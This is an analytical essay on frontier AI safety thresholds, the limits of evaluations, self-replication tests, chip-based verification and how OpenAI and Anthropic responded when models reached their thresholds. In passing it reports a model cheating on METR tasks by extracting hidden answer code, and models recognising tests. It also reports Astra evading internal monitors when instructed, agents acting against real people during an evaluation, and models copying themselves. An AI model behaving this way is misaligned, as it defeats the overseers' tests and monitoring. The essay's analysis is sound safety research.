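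Anterola and colleagues looked for a number compatible with all three. A developer working at double speed for a year makes two years' progress, a gain of 12 months. A developer working at five times the normal speed for three months makes 15 months' progress, which is also a gain of 12 months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds therefore require the same extra progress, and Google's wording is loose enough to fit. They proposed that a company crosses the common floor when its progress is at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months:

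(new score − old score) / time between the models ≥ 5 × earlier rate

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On Anthropic's version of it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was thus about 2.7 times as fast as before, but Anthropic had not crossed the floor, which would have required a gain of about 20 points in three months.

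This is much easier to audit than the original wording, since anyone with the scores and dates can repeat the calculation. But the conversion changed which cases the threshold covers. A company that progressed at 2.7 times its earlier rate for a year would gain about 20 extra months of progress, well over the 12 that the floor was supposed to represent. It still wouldn't cross the floor, because it would never reach five times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own threshold of double speed could catch this steady acceleration. A rule that counted the extra progress over any period of up to a year would catch both brief and sustained acceleration.

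The floor has practical weaknesses too. An auditor would have to judge whether AI, rather than more chips or staff, caused the acceleration, and a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. The floor also measures how fast developers built the newest model, not how fast they can build the next one with its help. Anthropic's July 2026 policy made the company's own test harder to meet by comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, as well as with the expected rate.

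### Three definitions of one danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, so these are a good test of how far the companies agree. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
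|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower threshold** | | | |
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help does | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and deploy them | Enables them to create known threats | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
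| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| **Upper threshold** | | | |
| What the model can do | Stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team can develop and deploy a new weapon | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out all the engineering of a biological threat without human help | No such threshold |
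| Company's response | Extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards | None |

A model could cross one company's lower threshold but not another's, even though the thresholds sound alike. Suppose that a model teaches novices to produce a known pathogen but not to spread it. It would cross OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating a threat, but might not cross Anthropic's, which also covers deployment. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, and therefore on the number of attempts as well as on the model. If Google thought very few people would try, it might conclude that even a model that helped with both production and deployment had not crossed its threshold.

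OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify what share of novices the model must be able to help. As AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, it could mean 0.01 percent of them, or one in 10,000, or it could mean all of them.

The companies don't share a definition of catastrophe either. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's figure is $1 billion, less than a hundredth of that. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, without a number, and addresses legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework in May explaining how its practices match the rules in California and the EU. A company can therefore use one definition of catastrophe to comply with regulations and a different one to make its most important decisions.

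Precise wording can also fail if it describes the wrong thing. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that many models already met its upper threshold, read literally, and it revised the threshold in May. The new wording is more specific about who gains what, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues tried to set a common floor for biological weapons and concluded that nobody can do so yet. An attacker has to plan, acquire materials, prepare the agent and release it, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning correctly and a 10 percent chance at each of the three practical stages, the overall chance is 0.05 percent. A model that made the planning perfect would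 double that chance, while one that raised each practical stage to 20 percent would multiply it by eight. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would help with the practical stages, which matter most. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already making those stages easier.

### What happens at the threshold

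Among the biological thresholds, only OpenAI's upper one resembles a red line, and OpenAI can lift the resulting halt on development itself by specifying safeguards it considers good enough. Google allows development to continue past its threshold if it judges the model secure enough against theft. Anthropic recommends measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It has separately made commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic is therefore acting like a player in a coordination game, for whom knowing what rivals are doing matters as much as knowing the threshold.

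Google also takes rivals into account. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the one with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them.

According to Anterola and colleagues, nine of the twelve policies METR compared contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The last figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a condition like OpenAI's counts the same as an unconditional promise would.

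*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the second of the five steps in setting a threshold. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, or said they "may consider" a pause.

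A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 percent overall. It would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. Companies could apparently improve their governance by copying each other, but better thresholds may require methods that none of them has yet. The grades measure what companies promise in writing and depend on the graders' judgment. Anthropic and Google have since published new versions of their policies.

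California's law may encourage vague commitments. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so a company that promises to stop at a specific test score takes on a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate" measures largely avoids. A shared minimum threshold would remove the advantage of being vague, but the law does not set one.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) separates warnings from halts more clearly. It was written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A yellow line is an early warning, after which a developer strengthens its safeguards and restricts deployment. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer suspends development, deployment or both. Rivals could see how a developer responds to a yellow line before they have to trust it to halt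 at a red line.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators followed the same steps with good data. They used accident records to set a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic system failure. At the time, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of one per billion hours. The figure of a hundred was arbitrary, but millions of flights have since shown whether the resulting aircraft are safe.

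Nuclear engineers had far fewer accidents to count, so the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American regulators later adopted a goal of no more than one in 10,000 for serious core damage. Five power reactors have suffered major core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The reactors differed in design and the number of accidents is small, but the record suggests that such calculations can be too optimistic.

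AI developers would find either method harder to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that the nuclear approach works when engineers can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. For biological weapons, there is also almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks to check an estimate against. Cyberattacks are the best candidate for a numerical limit, because breach reports and insurance claims can show within a few years whether the estimates were wrong.

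## Whether tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold

Breach reports and insurance claims come after the damage. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a rival deciding whether to trust that developer, needs to know beforehand whether the model has crossed the threshold. For a capability threshold, they have to rely on evaluations, which can place a harmless model above the threshold (a false alarm) or a dangerous one below it (a miss). Chance alone can cause either error, as a well-known cyber test illustrates.

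### Ten runs of a network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used for their cyber threshold. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

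Suppose that a red line forbids any model that completes this attack more than half the time. The older version seems to be below the line and the newer one above it, but ten runs are too few to tell. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, its ends are the rates p that satisfy

P(3 or more successes) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 7%, and

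P(3 or fewer successes) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 65%.

The same calculation for 6 successes gives 26 to 88 percent. Both intervals contain 50 percent, so the test doesn't clearly show whether either version's success rate is above or below it. A model that succeeds exactly half the time would complete three or fewer runs in 17 percent of such tests, and six or more in 38 percent. With ten runs, the whole interval falls on one side of 50 percent only if the model succeeds 0, 1, 9 or 10 times.

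More runs would narrow the confidence interval. If a model finishes 60 percent of its runs, the whole interval is above 50 percent after slightly more than 100 runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 on a harder AISI test. At that price, 200 runs would cost about $34,000, which is very little for a decision about releasing a leading model.

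A few runs are enough to tell models apart when they differ greatly. The harder test simulates a company network with much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Greek news site Enikos reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 12 for GPT-6 Astra, whose remaining run stopped early because of an infrastructure fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs give an interval of 74 to 100 percent for the success rate, well above a 50 percent threshold.

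A larger set of tasks can also distinguish between models that each solve only some of them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The confidence intervals for their success rates are roughly 32 to 45 percent and 11 to 20 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

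A model that always passes a test could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. AISI spent five months building its harder network, but "it was solved the first time we used it", as AISI admitted in a quotation carried by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets, better tools or human guidance might improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but the results could also overstate the threat to real companies. Help Net Security lists several reasons, including the absence of human defenders, a disabled Windows protection, and a router fault that let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

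### What a safety margin costs

A regulator can miss fewer dangerous models by acting on a score below the danger threshold, but it may then flag more harmless ones. Suppose that a model that completes an attack 30 percent of the time is harmless, one that completes it 70 percent of the time is dangerous, and each gets ten runs.

| Halt if the model succeeds at least | Chance of halting the harmless model | Chance of missing the dangerous model |
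|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 1% | 35% |
| 5 times | 15% | 5% |
| 3 times | 62% | 0.2% |

Lowering the trigger from five successes to three nearly eliminates misses, but it halts the harmless model more often than not. Developers bear most of the harm from a false alarm but share the harm from a miss with everyone else, so they have a reason to argue for the higher trigger. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted the risk of a false alarm when it said that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra.

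The chance of a miss also grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each built a model as dangerous as the one in the table, a trigger of five successes would miss at least one of the ten models 38 percent of the time. In the earlier illustration, one developer past the danger point was enough to harm all ten.

Adding a safety margin makes one kind of error less likely but the other more likely. Running the test more times reduces both. With 100 runs and a trigger of 50 successes, an evaluator would almost never misjudge either model in the table. However, more runs cannot show whether passing the test means the model is dangerous.

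### Two verdicts on self-replication

An AI that can copy itself may be hard to switch off, so many proposed lists of red lines include self-replication. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI had already crossed that line. They gave two freely downloadable models control of a computer and told each to make a running copy of itself there. A system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10. In one failed trial, the system responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down its own language model.

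A year later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concluded that models were unlikely to replicate themselves successfully under real-world conditions, but AISI had tested different things from the earlier team. The report reached this conclusion even though success rates on AISI's tests had risen from under 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to over 60 percent for two models by summer 2025.

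| | Fudan | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| The model's files | Already in its working folder | The model has to obtain them |
| A computer for the copy | Provided | The model has to obtain it, for example by paying a cloud provider and passing identity checks |
| After copying | The copy has to be running | The copy has to keep its access to the computer |
| Form of the test | One complete task | Separate, simplified tasks |

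The Fudan paper's phrase "without human assistance" could mean that nobody intervenes once the AI has started, or that nobody supplies the files and hardware either. The Fudan experiment meets only the first condition. AISI also describes self-replication as copying that nobody has explicitly requested. None of Fudan's successes would count under that definition, because the researchers requested every one. A treaty that simply banned AI from replicating itself would not settle whether the copying in the Fudan experiment was a violation.

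Each team's approach has a weakness. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up to the Fudan study, points out that earlier evaluators had tested only parts of the process. Completing the whole task is stronger evidence than completing parts of it, but Fudan's task left out the parts where someone might stop the AI. A model that fails AISI's component tasks probably can't replicate, but, as AISI acknowledges, a model that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. If replication had four stages and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

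The gap between the two kinds of test has since narrowed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that the freely downloadable model Qwen3.6-27B hacked and copied itself across a chain of four computers, exploiting a different weakness at each step. In the paper's tests, the success rate rose within a year from 6 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not release these models' files, so they could only have installed copies of some other model, which would not count as self-replication under a strict definition.

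Governments could remove much of the ambiguity by specifying who supplies the files and the computer, how long a copy must survive, and what defences it must overcome, but they would need to do so before a dispute arises. Developers around the world had already downloaded the two models Fudan tested by the time of the announcement, so a red line based on Fudan's definition would have come too late to keep such systems from spreading.

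### Novices in a biology laboratory

If a company's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps novices, the company can't measure that help by testing the model alone. AISI found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of people who used only the internet of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment. But writing a feasible plan doesn't show that someone can do the practical work.

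Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with that work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group any methods. The study mainly measured how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

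Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), and five without it did (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but with so few successes it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

The participants with AI did get further in the procedures, and 69 percent of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. To use this partial evidence, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the main result. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a red line forbade models that double a novice's chance of success, the largest public trial of its kind couldn't have settled whether the models had crossed it, because the interval includes values both above and below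 2.

The trial is still evidence against treating high scores on biology questions as proof of danger. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. A trial this slow can help calibrate faster tests, but a developer can rely on it to decide about a new model only by delaying the release until the results are in.

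### When a model cheats

Even a clear numerical result can depend on how the evaluator scores the test. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

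| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a red line were set at 40 hours, a working week, the model would be below it by the usual method and above it by the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which corresponds to about a year and a half of progress at AISI's estimate that time horizons on METR's software tasks double every 4.2 months.

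None of the three methods is clearly right. Stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model can do a week of programming. Discarding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data from several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. For a hacking threshold, finding a weakness in the test might even be the relevant skill. The best remedy would be to fix the weaknesses and rerun the tasks, although METR notes that the wording of instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

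METR did not call any of the figures robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It cited the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is plausible, but a rival would have to trust METR's reasoning and OpenAI's data as well as the test.

Even a more accurate measurement of the horizon would be hard to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon resembles a day's work by a new hire or a remote contractor who lacks background knowledge, not by an experienced employee. The tasks are also unusually well specified. A threshold for automated AI research would need evidence about how such scores translate into faster progress inside a company.

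Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, as AISI observed in a few cases when it reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts.

### Who could do the checking

A developer's rivals have little reason to accept its own tests, so another organisation would have to check them. Outside evaluators such as AISI, METR and Irregular already test models before or around release. They can compare several companies' models by the same method, but they depend on the companies for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, and that the public should not regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Even if a company never uses such a right, outsiders can't infer from an evaluator's silence that a model is safe.

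Outside test results can also go out of date, and the tests themselves can be interrupted. The newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed the older one without a new public release, so a result may be outdated even though the model's name hasn't changed. In August 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents with internet access took action against real people during an evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of its evaluation work could resume. An agreement that relied on AISI alone would have lacked some of its most important tests during the pause.

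Evaluators placed inside companies could follow a model through training and internal use. This matters most for AI that speeds up AI research, which a company might never release. METR argues that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Evaluators inside a company would see more trade secrets than outside testers, and might grow too close to its staff. They could limit the exposure of secrets by reporting only whether a model is below the threshold, like the inspector described earlier who keeps rivals from learning who is ahead.

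Auditors could examine a company's records and procedures to check whether it ran the tests it promised and reported all the results. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) maintains that limits on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. In the ten-run test, a model that succeeds half the time has a 17 percent chance of scoring three or lower. If its developer repeated the test five times and reported only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score that low would rise to 61 percent. An auditor with access to every run would notice that the other four scores were missing from the report.

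Inspectors could check whether a model has crossed a compute threshold by monitoring chips instead of testing the model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure, tamper-protected processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could verify claims about how the chip is used and, depending on the agreement, prevent forbidden uses. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of factories, chips and data centres. Countries that distrusted each other could design overlapping security components, or each could build the protective casing for the other's chips.

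Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examine one chip in 1,000 and recognise every compromised chip they examine, their chance of finding at least one among n compromised chips is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The chance of detection is about 10 percent for 100 compromised chips, 63 percent for 1,000, and 95 percent for 3,000. Sampling therefore works best for catching large violations, which suits a limit on training compute because training a leading model takes many chips. It protects much less against theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

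The system would also need to account for existing chips that lack the secure processor, which a country could stockpile. Even perfect monitoring would verify only computation, which is an imperfect proxy for danger.

### How quickly someone must notice cheating

No system of checks will catch every violation immediately, but an agreement may survive late detection if cheating brings only a small advantage. Aarne and Petrie calculate how small that advantage has to be, using a model in which two states have agreed to restrict AI and each can secretly defect. When the other state notices, it abandons the agreement too, and both race.

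They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. U(W) is the value of winning a race without disaster, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in disaster for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins. Losing the race counts as 0, the same as disaster. Defecting doesn't pay if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In one example, Aarne and Petrie value winning at 1.5 and put the chance of disaster at 10 percent. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster gives 1.35, so the defector's chance of winning, P(W|D), must stay below 1/1.35, or about 74 percent. If rivals would otherwise be evenly matched, immediate detection keeps that chance close to 50 percent, and each month of secret progress raises it.

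Nobody knows how much each secret month would raise the defector's chance of winning, so the calculation doesn't give a deadline in days. If each month added four percentage points, the other state would have to notice within six months. At the same rate, if winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit would fall to 56 percent and the deadline to about six weeks. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would be too slow for either deadline, but a continuous record from monitored chips might be fast enough.

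Greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep. If the utility of winning, U(W), is 1.5, even a party certain to win no longer gains by defecting once the chance of disaster exceeds one third. Aarne and Petrie give this cutoff as 1/U(W), or two thirds, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W).

The model probably somewhat overstates how stable agreements are, because it assigns losing to a rival no higher value than disaster. If losing is instead worth 0.3, a state that defects still gets some value when it loses, and the limit in the main example drops from 74 to about 68 percent. A state that is already ahead is also harder to satisfy. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, defection is worth 1.08, so the other side would have to offer concessions that make the agreement worth at least that much.

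Monitoring that only reports violations leaves the states with plenty of unrestricted chips, so a race could start very suddenly if the agreement fails. Chips that block violations are safer while the blocking works, but a state that discovers how to disable it gains a larger lead because its rival's chips remain restricted.

False alarms are also more dangerous here than in a company's own tests, because if detecting a violation ends the agreement, a mistaken accusation ends it too. If inspections take place every three months and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false report over five years is 64 percent. A wider safety margin would catch more cheating but produce more false reports, so the states would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a violation could accept more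 intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust, and an innocent state could do the same to clear its name.

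## What developers did when models reached their thresholds

When models began to reach the thresholds in company policies, no outside body had the power to decide what should happen. OpenAI and Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests, judged the results and chose their own responses. They added safeguards, held back some features and delayed some work for weeks, but no company abandoned a model in the cases below.

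### OpenAI's High and Critical models

In the framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens a new route. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do harm before release if someone stole it or if it acted on its own. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. Top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

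OpenAI first used the High level in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology as a precaution. It had announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security a month earlier, as its models approached the threshold. It also prepared early in cybersecurity, planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in that field. Both times the policy required safeguards before release, and OpenAI's own leaders judged whether they were adequate.

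About sixteen months after adopting the next level up, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. AI Lab Watch had called that threshold "extremely high" in 2025. OpenAI's 2026 announcements give the following order of events.

| Date | OpenAI's finding | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
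| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Kept many Astra tasks paused and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, but its safeguards are good enough for release | Limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | No new finding | Began the release |

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's explanation of High already included working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the two levels differ partly in degree, and applying the Critical level requires a judgment about how many systems count as "many".

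OpenAI's staff asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system without technical guidance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 41 hours in all to break into the official version of the browser and less than 12 to break into the operating system. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI could have cited that result, and the word "many" in the threshold's definition, to argue that Astra was still below the threshold. To its credit, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed it, even though this brought extra burdens.

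The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes pauses in some training, followed by smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time the company declared Astra Critical, it had strengthened the safeguards and restarted the large training run, so there was little left to halt. This is partly by design, because the policy requires OpenAI to start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross the threshold. But a company that chooses when to declare a model Critical can also time the declaration so that the halt never takes full effect.

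### The safeguards on Astra

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organizations would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it within days. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing a demonstration of an attack. OpenAI thus used Critical as a trigger for restrictions on use, not as a red line.

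It is harder to judge whether the restrictions are adequate. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because these were unusually difficult requests and OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

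Another safeguard relies on monitors that read the model's written reasoning and stop unauthorized actions. According to the system card, Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI answers that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. That may well be true, but the release then depends more on the model's good behaviour and less on the monitoring meant to catch bad behaviour.

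Outside organisations tested Astra, but OpenAI decided what the results meant and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Irregular tested the model's cyber skills, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested its knowledge of biology and its refusals. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems, tested whether hidden instructions could hijack it.

### Anthropic's thresholds

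Anthropic had acted on a threshold before OpenAI did. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It could not rule out that the model needed them, and its policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic had also pledged in the policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the safeguards for Opus 4 were ready, so it did not have to pause.

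Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In September it concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the upper one. This finding allowed Anthropic to keep its existing arrangements. Anthropic made the judgement itself, as it had with Opus 4.

The Opus 5.5 case is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it reached a threshold unprepared. The Astra case is more informative because in August 2026 OpenAI had a model that might be Critical and security it considered inadequate for some of the work. OpenAI stopped that work, continued the rest, and was selling the model within four weeks.

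### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When a company adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it risks adding them unnecessarily to reduce the chance of releasing a dangerous model without them. Suppose that extra safeguards cost $1 million and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $20 million in damage on average. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 percent. A developer who waited for proof of danger would save money on some unnecessary safeguards but would sometimes release a dangerous model without protection.

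The drawback of this approach is that the public doesn't learn whether the model crossed the threshold. In the example, outsiders learn from the announcement only that the developer puts the chance above 5 percent. The chance could be 6 percent or 95 percent, and the developer doesn't need to find out which because it would respond the same way.

The uncertainty about Astra's cyber skills lasted 25 days, but in biology it has lasted much longer. OpenAI was still treating Astra as High "precautionarily" in September 2026, fourteen months after it first took this step. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of the three have become too easy to be informative. Astra scored 63 percent on one of those two, below the warning level of 80, and exceeded that level only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. This is a sensible way to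 avoid underestimating a model that has learned to refuse, but it makes the result an upper limit on what Astra can do. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with people may change its conclusion.

Not knowing whether a model is High also makes it harder to learn where the danger begins. If the model goes on sale with safeguards and nothing bad happens, either the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous, and even a hundred such releases wouldn't show which. Precautionary declarations therefore do little to establish the precise threshold that cooperation depended on in Barrett's model.

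Developers need more evidence to rule a capability out than to say they can't rule it out. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology because it stayed below the warning level on all four of the company's current tests. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI says that setting their warning levels was difficult and that its choices are preliminary. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them. OpenAI's conclusion may be right, but it is much less secure than four results below the warning level suggest.

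The reasoning also works better for triggers than for red lines. If a developer had to give up the model instead of adding safeguards, the loss from acting might be 10 rather than 1. It would then stop only if it thought the chance of danger was above 50 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to act early partly because they gave up fairly little by doing so.

### What rivals did

OpenAI's statement of 7 August was close to the kind of public announcement that von Wendt proposes. If announcing that a model has crossed a threshold restrains rival developers, there should have been some sign of restraint in the following weeks.

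Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, within hours of OpenAI's declaration, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). It limited Mythos 5.1 to organizations it had chosen. The timing itself shows little, because a few hours is too short to cancel a launch in response to a rival's press release. But Anthropic had known for 25 days that OpenAI might have a Critical model, and it still went ahead. This is only one launch by one company, and Anthropic may have made changes it didn't announce, but there is no public sign that any rival paused because of Astra.

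Rivals had not agreed to pause, either. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the triggers in these policies are internal. When a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, only OpenAI has to respond.

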